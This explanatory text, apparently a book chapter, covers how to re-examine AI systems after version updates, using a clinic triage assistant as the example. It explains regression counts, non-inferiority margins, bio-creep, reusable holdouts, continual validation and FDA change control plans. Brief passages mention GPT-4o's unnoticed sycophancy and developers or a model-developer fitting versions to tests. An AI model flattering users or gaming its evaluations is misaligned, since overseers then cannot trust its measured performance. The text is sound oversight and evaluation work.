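Most updates improve the average score but break some cases that used to work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within families of small models whose weights anyone can download. The updates raised average accuracy across multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of 164 programming tasks, the old models had solved between 43 and 125, and each new model failed between 10 and 17 of the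 tasks its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% of them.

Examiners would save a lot of work if they could predict which cases an update will break. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, including how confident each model was and how far the new model's probabilities had moved from the old one's. The old model's low confidence was a fairly good warning on one set of multiple-choice questions, but close to useless on the 164 programming tasks. No signal worked best everywhere. The clinics therefore can't safely limit retesting to the messages on which the old version had low confidence.

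The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This gave a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they highlight, because the old model gets some cases wrong that the new one handles correctly.

Updates can damage the scoring standard as well as the system being tested. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used the same prompts to ask successive versions of language models how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the models' grades with those of human assessors.

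| Update to the model grader | Exact agreement with people, simple prompt | Exact agreement with people, rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 | 46.8% to 54.1% | 52.1% to 52.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |

The first update made the grader worse with one prompt and better with the other. The Gemini update raised agreement with both prompts, but with the simple prompt the new version still misgraded 5.7% of the cases that the older version had graded correctly. If the clinics' examiners use a model grader and its supplier updates it, the assistant's score may change even though the assistant is the same.

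### Running both versions on the same scenarios

The most useful comparison gives both versions the same scenarios and counts the cases in which one is right and the other wrong. Suppose the clinics run the old and new assistants on 500 messages:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 435 | 15 (broken) |
| Old version wrong | 20 (fixed) | 30 |

The old version got 450 right and the new one 455, so the score rose by one percentage point. *McNemar's test* assesses whether such a gain could be due to chance. It excludes the 465 messages on which both versions were right or both were wrong, because they favour neither version. If the update had no overall effect, each of the other 35 would be equally likely to be fixed or broken, like a coin toss. Thirty-five tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 15 about half the time, so the *p-value*, the probability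 of a difference at least this large by chance alone, is 0.50. At least 24 of the 35 would have had to be fixed for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The clinics therefore have no clear evidence of an improvement, and there are 15 new errors. The physicians should read these one by one, because McNemar's test counts an unnecessary phone call and a missed heart attack equally. One new error may matter more than all 20 fixed cases.

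Using the same messages also makes the estimate more precise. The difference in score has a standard error of

√(fixed + broken − (fixed − broken)² / n) / n

which is 1.2 percentage points here and gives a 95% interval from −1.3 to +3.3 points. If the clinics had tested each version on a different 500 messages, the standard error would have been about 1.9 points, and they would have needed roughly two and a half times as many messages to match the paired result.

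#### Marking only the disagreements

A paired comparison can also save physicians' time. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when language models should answer or hand over to a person, recommends measuring how often consecutive versions choose a different outcome for the same request, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the clinics run both versions on 10,000 old messages and the classes differ on 2% of them, physicians have to mark only those 200. At five minutes each, that takes about 17 hours, compared with 833 for all 10,000.

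This comparison finds every message in the sample whose class the update changed, but it doesn't detect errors that both versions make, so it measures how the versions differ, not how good either is. As *RADE* acknowledges, it also misses changes in an answer's content when the class stays the same. For example, the assistant might still classify a message as an emergency but no longer tell the patient to call an ambulance.

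### Separating an update from chance

The update may not have caused all 15 broken cases. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also asked one version the same questions again, and its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another, as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). On 500 two-choice questions, those rates would produce 14 and 35 changed answers without any update, and 35 is also the number of messages that switched between right and wrong in the example above.

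The clinics can measure this noise by running the old version twice and counting the cases that seem fixed or broken. They can then repeat individual cases. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts the *reliable change index* from clinical psychology, which divides a change in score by the standard error of that change. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

Suppose the old version handles the message about the tight chest correctly in 9 of 10 runs, and the new version in 6 of 10. In a simplified calculation, the change is 0.30 and its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/10 + 0.6 × 0.4/10), or 0.18. The index is 1.65, so the decline could be chance. If the results were 18 of 20 and 12 of 20, the index would be 2.33. But an examiner who calculated it for 500 messages could expect up to 25 false alarms, so a high value is better treated as a reason to run that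 message again.

The way the clinics choose their old cases can also mislead them. Many developers keep a *regression set* of cases that a new version must still pass. If the old version handled each of 500 cases correctly 95% of the time, and the clinics keep only the cases it passed, about 5% of those will fail on the next run even if nothing has changed. A set of the old version's failures has the opposite bias and makes almost any update look like an improvement. *RADE* recommends a fresh set of cases alongside the saved one. The saved cases show whether a known fault has returned, and a fresh random sample gives a fairer estimate of the overall change.

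#### Ten runs of each version

Difficult scenarios often take so long that examiners can run each one only a few times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used a simulated computer network to see whether a model can carry out a complete attack. One model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer checkpoint (a saved state of a model) succeeded in 6 of 10.

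The success rate doubled, but the evidence that the newer checkpoint is better is weak. By *Fisher's exact test*, if the two versions were equally capable, chance would divide the nine successes in 20 runs at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (a p-value of about 0.37). The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 60. With 30 runs of each version and the same success rates, the p-value would be about 0.04.

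Three successes in ten runs show that the first model can complete the attack, which may be all that someone assessing the danger needs to know. Measuring how much an update has changed the model takes more runs.

### How much worse may a new version be?

When the supplier changes something for other reasons, such as cost or security, the clinics may only need to know that the new version isn't much worse. A high p-value does not show this, because a test with very few messages can produce one even if the new version is much worse.

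A *non-inferiority test* can show that the new version is not much worse than the old one, even when the data fail to show an improvement. Before seeing any results, the clinics choose a margin, the largest drop in the score that they would accept. The new version passes if the confidence interval for the change in score excludes a drop that large. In the example with 20 fixed and 15 broken messages, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 1.0 − 1.645 × 1.18 = −0.9 points, so the new version passes with a margin of one point but fails with a margin of half a point.

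If the two versions are in fact equally good, the number of messages needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

n = 6.2 × d / m²

where d is the share of messages on which one version is right and the other wrong, and m is the margin. With d at 7% and a margin of one point, the clinics need about 4,300 messages. At 2% they need about 1,240, so an update that changes few decisions takes less work to approve.

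One overall margin isn't enough, for the same reason that one overall failure rate isn't. Suppose 100 of the 500 messages were possible emergencies, and the update fixed three of them and broke four. The assistant still passes overall, but the lower bound for that group is a loss of 5.3 points, which most clinicians would not accept. The clinics need a separate, stricter margin for emergencies and a larger sample of them. Small permitted losses can also add up over several updates, because the margin applies to one update at a time.

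For some components, a change in either direction is a problem. If a model grader becomes more lenient, for example, its new scores can't be compared with old ones. An *equivalence test* requires the whole interval to lie within a margin on both sides of zero. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applied this test to five updates of language models that mark essays, using a standard measure of agreement between graders, and none passed. Agreement rose by 0.025 to 0.059 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, and fell by 0.090 to 0.128 with version 4.6. For the Llama update, the interval ran from −0.013 to +0.030, so the study found no clear change but could not establish equivalence either.

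### Which evidence still applies after an update?

The clinics' scenarios and their description of the assistant's task usually remain valid after an update, because they describe patients and not the assistant. The scoring standard also remains valid, unless the update lets the assistant respond in ways the standard does not cover, such as asking a question. If the grader has changed, examiners can rescore the old version's saved answers with the new grader. They must save those answers in advance, because suppliers withdraw old versions. During the essay-marking study, for example, one supplier restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4.

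The old version's results are harder to reuse. A new version can fail only where the old one also failed or where the update broke something, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of newly broken cases

Suppose the old version passed 2,995 messages, which puts its failure rate below 0.1%, and the new version then passes 299 of the same messages, chosen at random. Those 299 passes show only that the update causes new failures on less than 1% of messages. Adding the two bounds puts the new version's failure rate below 1.1%, which is slightly worse than the 1% bound the clinics would get from the 299 passes alone. When a system rarely fails, even ten times as many earlier tests don't lower the bound, because the clinics still have to find out how often the update causes new failures.

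The calculation is more helpful when the old version fails fairly often and its failure rate is well measured. Sun and colleagues use a version of it for AI agents that analyse data, where a false-positive rate near 5% is acceptable. They run the new version and a trusted reference analysis on the same simulated data, then count the errors the new version adds and removes. They need far fewer simulations when the two seldom disagree.

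#### Showing that a change cannot affect a result

Results from the old version carry over if the changed part cannot influence them. How much of the examination has to be repeated therefore depends on where in the system the change is.

| Change to the assistant | Old results that still apply |
|---|---|
| A stricter self-harm filter that works separately from the language model | Those for messages that the old and new filters both let through, or both intercept in the same way |
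| Access to medication lists | Those for patients with no list, if the model receives exactly the same text as before |
| A new line in the instructions | None automatically, because the model reads the line with every message |
| A retrained language model | Only checks that do not depend on the model, such as the 48 combinations in the release code |

The clinics can establish the first case with little work by running both filters on all the old messages and repeating the examination only where the filters' results differ. The second case needs more care, because if the supplier adds a sentence to the instructions telling the model that medication lists exist, the text the model receives changes for everyone.

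Developers can also design a system so that more of its test results still apply after an update. Sun and colleagues consider an agent that must follow one of a fixed list of analysis methods, each of which ends in ordinary code that computes the decision. Examiners test a pessimistic rule that claims a discovery whenever any of the permitted methods would. Whichever method a language model picks, the agent cannot produce false positives more often than this rule does. The supplier can therefore replace the model without retesting the false-positive rate, as long as the list stays the same. The new model may still choose methods that miss more real discoveries.

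Checking each method separately would not be enough. In one example, two statistical tests each have a false-positive rate of about 5%, but an agent that tries the second whenever the first finds nothing has a rate of 5.9%. More generally, Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two well-supported claims do not automatically support a conclusion drawn from combining them. The claims must concern the same system, population, conditions, outcome and period, or separate evidence must link them. For example, "the old version passed" and "the supplier changed only its tone" may both be true without showing that the new version would pass.

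That gap is especially hard to close when a network is retrained. In ordinary software, a programmer can often show that the code for refunds never calls the code for addresses. But training can alter every weight in a language model, and the same weights help produce answers about coughs, chest pain and tablets. A supplier who trains the assistant to write more warmly can state what the new training data contained, but not which of the assistant's other decisions will stay the same. GPT-4o's expert testers missed its sycophancy while they were paying attention to tone and style.

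## How can checks stay valid over many updates?

The clinics' supplier sends a new version every month, so the clinics will repeat their tests 12 times a year. A test that is sound for one update can give misleading results when examiners reuse it many times, even if nobody cheats.

### Bad versions that pass by luck

A version that fails on 1% of messages has about a 5% chance of handling 299 random messages without an error. If the supplier submits 20 such versions and the clinics test each on 299 new messages, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64. A stricter test delays this problem but doesn't remove it. Sun and colleagues calculate that the probability of passing at least one bad version exceeds one half after 14 bad versions at 95% confidence and after 139 at 99.5%.

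These figures assume that every version is bad, but only slightly over the limit. If 5 of the 20 were bad, the probability would be 23%. A version that failed on 3% of messages would pass only about once in 9,000 attempts, so the bad versions that pass by luck are mostly those slightly over the limit. The risk is greater if the supplier responds to each failure by resubmitting almost the same version until one passes. The clinics therefore have to count failed attempts as well as approvals.

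### Small losses that add up

Suppose the clinics accept any version that scores at most two points below the previous one. An assistant that gets 92% of messages right could be replaced by one that gets 90% right, then 88%. After ten updates, the clinics could be using one that gets 72% right, even though each comparison was correct that the new version was not much worse than the previous one. Statisticians call this *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials, where approved drugs can gradually get worse if each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the latest approved one.

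The biostatisticians Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem in simulated medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The FDA had just suggested letting companies change such software under a protocol agreed in advance, but had not said what the protocol should contain. Feng et al. point out that companies also have commercial reasons to change a product, because competitors find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

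The simulated device sorts patients into ill and healthy. Its *sensitivity* is the share of ill patients it detects, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it clears. An update counts as acceptable here if neither measure falls by more than five points and at least one improves. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from version to version. Every change met the definition, but any two consecutive changes together lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed versions first improved and then alternately got worse and better.

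| Comparison that a new version must pass | Final sensitivity, slow decline | Final sensitivity, improvement and then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the first version stays in use | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| With the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| With the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| With every approved version so far, under an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the last version allowed bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing only with the first version prevented it, but in the second simulation it let later versions lose much of what earlier ones had gained. The last policy in the table did well in both simulations. It tests a new version against each approved one, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. The error budget keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive proposals at 0.2 or less. Each test uses part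 of the budget, which becomes available again once the test is no longer within the latest 15 proposals.

Strict checks reduce the benefit of good updates. In a simulation where every proposed version was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under the strict policy, 77.1% when new versions only had to match the last one, and 79.0% with no checks. The strict policy also relies on a better version staying better. When the versions' relative merits changed over time, the policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the first version would have had 77.3%. Feng and colleagues conclude that an automatic policy cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the policy.

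The clinics can apply the main lesson without the full procedure by measuring the margin from the best version they have approved so far. With a margin of two points, an assistant that once scored 92% could fall below 90% only by chance, however many updates followed.

### Scenarios that developers learn

The first two problems arise even if every test uses new scenarios. Examiners often reuse scenarios because new ones are expensive, which lets developers fit the system to the test. If developers can read the stored cases, they could in principle build a version that handles only those cases correctly.

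Hiding the test cases helps, but a supplier told only whether it passed or failed still learns something about them. If it fails, changes one instruction and then passes, it will keep the instruction and build on it, even though the change may have helped only with a few test messages.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much reusing a *holdout set*, data that developers keep out of training and use for testing, can inflate a score. The researchers generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and put half of the cases in the holdout set. An imaginary analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data and kept those that also passed a check on the holdout set. She then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. Because the labels were random, no classifier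 could have a true accuracy above 50%. Her classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although she had used that set only for a yes-or-no check on each attribute.

Their remedy is a *reusable holdout*, a program that stands between the analyst and the hidden data. In the version called Thresholdout, it works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a classifier, and the program computes its score on the training data and on the holdout set.
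2. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the holdout set agrees.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one unit from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering, and the analyst needs a new holdout set.

The threshold also varies at random, so the analyst cannot find it by trial and error. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout reported scores within about four points of the true values, although the researchers used weaker settings than their proof requires.

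A second algorithm, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no and can report only a limited number of failures. Its guarantee comes from counting the versions a supplier could submit. If the supplier learns nothing about the hidden messages except the results, each version can depend on the messages only through earlier passes and fails. Over 12 updates, that allows at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048 = 4,095 different versions. A bad version, one that fails on at least 1% of messages, passes n random messages with probability at most 0.99ⁿ. The probability that any bad version passes is therefore at most 4,095 × 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 1,126 messages.

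| How the clinics test 12 updates | Messages needed to keep the total risk of a bad pass below 5% |
|---|---|
| New messages for every update | 12 × 546 = 6,552 |
| One hidden set, results reported as pass or fail | 1,126 |
| One hidden set, withdrawn after the second failure | 732 |

The last row is lower because a sequence with at most one earlier failure leaves only 78 possible versions. The same kind of counting supports Blum and Hardt's method for keeping machine-learning competition leaderboards accurate, described in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also proposes a mechanism that returns only yes or no, and this one accepts a wider range of hypotheses than Thresholdout.

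The calculation fails if the supplier learns anything else. Telling it which messages the assistant got wrong would reveal far more than a pass or fail result. The clinics also have to send the hidden messages to the assistant to test it, so a supplier that hosts the assistant and keeps logs could read them.

### How continual validation works

Sun and colleagues combine remedies for all three problems in *continual validation*, a method for AI agents that analyse data. They want to keep the false-positive rate, the probability of claiming a discovery when there is none, at or below α = 0.05 for every decision. They also set a *lifetime risk*, δ = 0.005, the highest acceptable probability that the checks ever approve a version whose false-positive rate exceeds a slightly stricter limit, α′ = 0.0452.

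1. Before the first update, the examiners choose a set of scenarios in which there is nothing to discover. They also choose a reference analysis, a standard statistical procedure whose false-positive rate they can bound.
2. When a developer proposes a version, the examiners freeze its model, instructions, tools and code. If the version uses a new kind of information, they add scenarios in which that information varies.
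3. They simulate new data in every scenario. Nobody can have fitted the version to these data, because the data did not exist before the freeze.
4. They run the version and the reference analysis on the same data and compute an exact upper confidence bound on the version's false-positive rate in each scenario.
5. They approve the version only if the bound is at most α′ in every scenario. Otherwise the current version stays in use.
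6. Whether the version passes or fails, it uses up its share of the lifetime risk.

Update number r gets the share

δᵣ = 6(δ − δ₀) / (π²r²)

where δ₀ is a small part of the risk set aside for errors in the reference bounds. The second update gets a quarter of the first one's share, and the tenth gets a hundredth. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the shares never exceed δ − δ₀ in total, even if the updates never end.

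The main theorem states that

P(any version ever passes with a false-positive rate above α′ in a tested scenario) ≤ δ₀ + δ₁ + δ₂ + … = δ

The theorem holds because a version that exceeds the limit in some scenario can pass only if the confidence bound for its worst scenario is too low. When the reference bounds are correct, this happens with probability at most δᵣ, and adding the shares gives the result. More scenarios do not require a larger budget, because a version has to pass all of them. The theorem also makes no assumption about the developer, who may adapt to every earlier result or try to defeat the test.

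Any single decision in a covered scenario then has a false-positive probability of at most α′ + (1 − α′)δ, which equals the target of 0.05. The fixed reference analysis also prevents bio-creep, in which small increases in the error rate accumulate from one version to the next.

Later updates get smaller shares of the budget, so they need more evidence, but the amount needed grows slowly. The table applies the same schedule to the clinics, with a total budget of 5% and a limit of one failure in 100 messages.

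| Update | Share of the 5% budget | New messages needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.04% | 348 |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 486 |
| 12th | 0.021% | 843 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 1,265 |

If the clinics knew there would be only 12 updates, equal shares would take fewer messages in total but would leave no budget for a thirteenth update.

### Two experiments with changing agents

Sun and colleagues tested the method on two agents. One decides whether a test drug delivers its active substance to the body as a reference drug does. The other decides, from a 14-day comparison, whether to launch a new feature in a shopping application. The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds to raise the agent's *power*, the probability that it claims a discovery when there is one. The researchers repeated the ten rounds 20 times for each of five ways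 of deciding which updates to adopt.

| Rule for adopting updates | Drug agent: runs with a version above 0.05 | Shopping agent: runs with a version above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everything | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Adopt if power improves | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Test on the same stored studies each time | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Choose from a menu tested once at the start | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
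| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

When the researchers adopted every update, false-positive rates reached 0.098 for the drug agent and 0.183 for the shopping agent. With continual validation, the rates were at most 0.045 and 0.044. The agents still improved, reaching 82% and 96% of the power achieved when the researchers adopted only those of the same developer's updates that were valid and raised power. The fixed menu was equally safe but reached only 52% and 80%, because it could not include decision rules that the developer invented later.

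In one run, the developer proposed checking the shopping data every day and launching at the first good result, which raised the false-positive rate to 0.17. Continual validation rejected this update. The developer then proposed allowing early launches only on very strong evidence, with an adjusted threshold on the last day. The final version had a false-positive rate of 0.043 and a power of 0.21, so a version can reach a high share of the achievable power and still have low power.

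For the shopping agent, checks on the stored studies reached 98% of the achievable power and let no invalid version through. All six updates that would have exceeded 0.05 did so in scenarios that the stored studies covered, whereas the drug agent's harmful updates went wrong in scenarios that the stored studies did not cover. These results support testing a wide range of scenarios more strongly than they support simulating new data each time, although the theorem requires the new data. Ten rounds are also too few to show how the method performs over hundreds of updates.

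### Known answers, cheap simulation and good coverage

The examiners in these experiments know the right answer because they create the data. If they simulate a new feature that changes nothing, any decision to launch it is an error. For a patient's message, by contrast, physicians usually have to decide the right answer.

The method also needs thousands of simulated data sets per scenario. At the margin used for the shopping agent, a version that adds no false positives to those of the reference analysis needs 1,414 data sets per scenario at the first update and 4,050 at the thousandth. Without the reference analysis, an equally accurate version would need about 28,000 at the first update. The researchers could run this many tests because fixed code made the final calculations, so they did not have to run the language model on every data set.

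The guarantee covers only the tested scenarios, and only if real data resemble the simulated data. Sun and colleagues tried the approved drug agents in 690 other scenarios, and the false-positive rate stayed within 0.05 in at least 666 of them. It rose as high as 0.058 when volunteers' results influenced whether they dropped out. Examiners can cover more scenarios by also drawing some at random after the freeze. In a further experiment, examiners using random scenarios rejected 12 updates that raised the false-positive rate at sample sizes outside the fixed set. Random scenarios extend the guarantee to most of the range they are drawn from, but not to situations outside it.

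### Approved decision paths

Examiners can avoid repeating many tests by using the pessimistic rule described earlier, which counts an error whenever any approved decision path would make one. For this rule, Sun and colleagues require that the software enforce the list of paths and that the language model compute nothing that enters the decision, though it may select a path.

Suppose the clinics let the model only pass a message to a nurse or send the patient a fixed tick-box questionnaire. Ordinary code then turns the patient's answers into a class. The assistant can wrongly tell a patient to wait only if the code would do so given that patient's answers. Once the clinics have tested the questionnaire, the supplier can replace the model every week without raising the rate of such errors.

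The shortcut stops working if the model chooses among several questionnaires. The skin rash questionnaire might classify a man having a heart attack as "routine", and the pessimistic rule would count that as an error even if the model never chose that questionnaire for such a patient. The rule would count errors for so many patients that it could not support approval. Approved paths therefore work best where the model's choice cannot do much harm, and the clinics learn little from them about the model's judgement.

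A change that only makes the assistant hand over more messages to the nurse also needs no new test for wrong classifications, because it cannot cause more of them. It can still overload the nurse, so the clinics would have to measure the nurse's workload separately.

### Decisions that only experts can score

Continual validation also works for risks other than false positives. Sun and colleagues note that the framework needs only a valid upper confidence bound on the risk. The clinics could use the share of decisions that physicians reject, if they test each frozen version on a new random sample of messages and the physicians keep to the same standard. The guarantee would not cover mistakes that the physicians miss.

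For ordinary messages, this is practical but takes a lot of work. At 200 messages a day, the clinics receive about 6,000 a month, far more than the 843 they need for the twelfth update, but marking 843 decisions at five minutes each would take about 70 hours. The clinics should draw the messages only after the supplier has frozen the version. After the test, they can give those messages to the supplier, because they will not use them in the next test.

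Possible emergencies are too rare for this, because they make up 1% of messages and the clinics receive only about 60 a month. Even if the system passed all 60, the clinics could conclude only that its failure rate was below 6% with the first update's share of the budget, or below 13% with the twelfth's. A reusable hidden set is more useful. At that rate, the clinics would need a year to collect the 732 cases for the last row of the earlier table, and could then use them for a year of monthly tests. They could report only pass or fail, and would have to withdraw the set after the second failure. They could also keep a separate open set of emergencies to help the supplier find faults, which would play no part in approval.

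They also need a fixed reference version of the assistant, because physicians' standards can change. If physicians mark the old and new versions' answers together without knowing which is which, stricter marking lowers both scores and leaves the difference roughly the same. For the hidden set, the old version's saved answers are enough. Testing on new messages requires a working copy of the old version, which the clinics would have to secure in their contract with the supplier.

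Finally, someone has to decide how long the error budget should last. If the clinics start a new 5% budget every year, the probability of at least one bad approval in ten years could be as high as 40%. Halving the budget adds only about 69 messages to each test with new messages.

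## When must a system be examined again?

The clinics' monthly tests begin when the supplier announces a new version. But suppliers do not announce every change, and patients and nurses change too. A new examination can therefore start on a set date, when somebody learns of a change, or when monitoring produces a warning.

### Dates, changes and warnings

Fixed dates suit pilots, whose skills fade gradually, but the assistant has 12 versions a year. If the clinics examined it every January, they would test one version and use the other 11 untested. A fault that appeared at a random time would go unexamined for six months on average, while the assistant answered about 36,500 messages. The advantage of a fixed date is that the check would take place even if nobody had noticed a problem, for example because the supplier had hidden a change and the nurses had stopped looking for errors.

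If the clinics examine the system again when they know it has changed, they can test the new version before any patient uses it. But they will miss changes that the supplier does not report, as well as drift caused by events such as a new virus. Somebody also has to decide which changes are large enough to require a new examination.

Monitoring can reveal unreported changes and drift, but only after patients have received the advice. Suppose a nurse reviews 20 random replies a day, or 600 a month, and the clinics investigate when she finds 12 or more errors in a month. If the assistant normally fails on 1% of messages, there will be a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 3%, the chance of an alarm within a month is about 95%. The same rise among the 60 possible emergencies would increase expected errors from 0.6 to 1.8 a month, too small a difference to distinguish from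 chance.

Official incident reports cannot replace such reviews. *AEGIS*, a paper on regulating adaptive medical AI, points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline, because that is not a reportable event.

### How fast does evidence lose its force?

Srivastava and Sah argue that the time between examinations should depend on how quickly the evidence ages, rather than on calendar convention. They illustrate this with a formula:

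confidence at time t ≈ C₀ × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

A system must be examined again when confidence in its approval falls to a threshold τ. If confidence is C₀ at the time of the examination, t₀, and decays exponentially at a rate λ as the evidence weakens, this happens ln(C₀/τ)/λ after t₀. Suppose the clinics start with a confidence of 0.95 and require 0.90. They have to examine the assistant again after about five months if λ is 0.01 a month, and after about one month if λ is 0.05.

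The formula is hard to use because Srivastava and Sah have not measured λ for any system. Their "confidence" is a rating of how well the evidence supports a decision, not the probability that the assistant is safe. The formula also conflicts with their account, because it makes confidence fall to zero, while they expect confidence to fall to whatever level would be justified without any evidence.

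A smooth curve can describe how evidence ages as the patient population slowly changes, but not the effect of an update, which can make evidence obsolete at once. Srivastava and Sah concede that real decay often comes in jumps. The clinics could therefore set a maximum interval between tests based on how fast evidence ages, and treat each update as a separate reason to test. They could estimate that rate by testing one frozen version on new messages every quarter. If its failure rate hardly changed in a year, drift alone would not justify quarterly testing.

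### Linking evidence to the parts of a system

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a register that records which parts of a system each piece of evidence depends on. An entry lists the exact model, instructions, tools, data and safeguards at the time of the test, along with a review date. It also rates how much the evidence depends on each part. When a part changes, the organisation looks up what to do:

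| How much the evidence depends on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Evidence no longer valid |
| To a relevant degree | No action | Review | Retest |
| Only slightly | No action | No action | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for a retest can support the existing approval until a deadline, but it cannot support a wider scope. If an entry lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest.

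The method's weak point is its classification of changes, because the size of a change does not reliably predict its effects. A supplier could call one new line in the instructions a patch, and the clinics would only review the evidence, even if the line altered many decisions. The clinics could review twelve monthly patches in this way without testing the system again. Srivastava acknowledges that the register does not account for accumulated patches and advises organisations to set a limit on them. He also states that nobody has validated the method empirically, and his worked example, a customer-service agent that issues refunds, is invented.

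The register is only one part of the proposal, which combines four activities. The last column applies them to the clinics.

| Activity | What it establishes | Example at the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Review on a set date | Whether the evidence and approval are still current | The approval expires after 90 days unless the clinics renew it |
| Continuous monitoring | Whether a measurement has crossed a preset limit | Software counts how often nurses overrule the assistant |
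| Scheduled challenge | Whether safeguards and monitors still work | Examiners put known errors in the nurse's queue and count how many she finds |
| Reassessment after an event | Whether particular evidence still holds | The clinics test again after a model change or a patient's complaint |

If nurses overrule the assistant less often, the assistant may have improved, or the nurses may have become less attentive. The other activities share this ambiguity, but the scheduled challenge uses known errors to help the clinics tell the two explanations apart.

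Srivastava suggests different intervals for different levels of risk. At the highest level, staff check automated signals daily, review them weekly and retest safeguards monthly, and an approval lasts at most 90 days. At the lowest level, an approval can last a year. The clinics' assistant would belong at the highest level, because a patient with a heart attack could die before the weekly review. These intervals are illustrative defaults, and no data support 90 days over 60 or 120.

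### Planned changes to medical devices

Under the FDA's predetermined change control plans, a known change triggers a new examination, but the agency does most of its work in advance. It reviews the plan, and the company then tests each new version itself. The U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* lets a company make a change without a further application if the change is consistent with its approved plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

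In the December 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA explained that the company must set the pass criteria in the plan. If a version fails them, the company cannot rely on the plan to release it and will probably need a new application. A company that releases it anyway risks seizure of the device or a court injunction.

The rules also offer some protection against bio-creep. Many companies get a device approved by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the FDA requires the company to compare its new device with the authorised version of the older one, as it was before any changes under the plan. The company can use a changed version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

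#### A lung-disease program and its second version

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, from CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Fibresolve's developers tested a second version under such a plan. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung-capacity measurement is missing, the program uses the old version.

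The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Old version | New version | Change, with 95% interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ill patients detected | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Share of other patients cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 points on either measure, so the new version passed easily. The results do not show that it is better, because both intervals include zero.

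The margin needs more scrutiny than the result. The old version detected only 34 of the 83 ill patients, and a true loss of almost 10 points would mean missing about eight more. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues based the margin on the lower confidence bound of the old version's performance, which for detection was 31.0%, ten points below the measured rate. With this method, a smaller first study produces a wider interval and therefore a more lenient test for the next version. A margin should instead depend on how many missed patients doctors would accept.

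The developers already knew how the old version had performed on these 300 patients. One reuse probably reveals little, but the risk would grow if they tested a third and fourth version on the same patients.

#### Few companies use the plans

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The study she describes could not identify why so few had one.

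A plan would also be hard to write for the clinics' assistant. The Fibresolve developers knew which measurements they would add, but a company that builds on another company's language model cannot describe next year's model in the same detail. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, an authorised plan is not blanket permission for new uses, autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

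### Other legal and company rules

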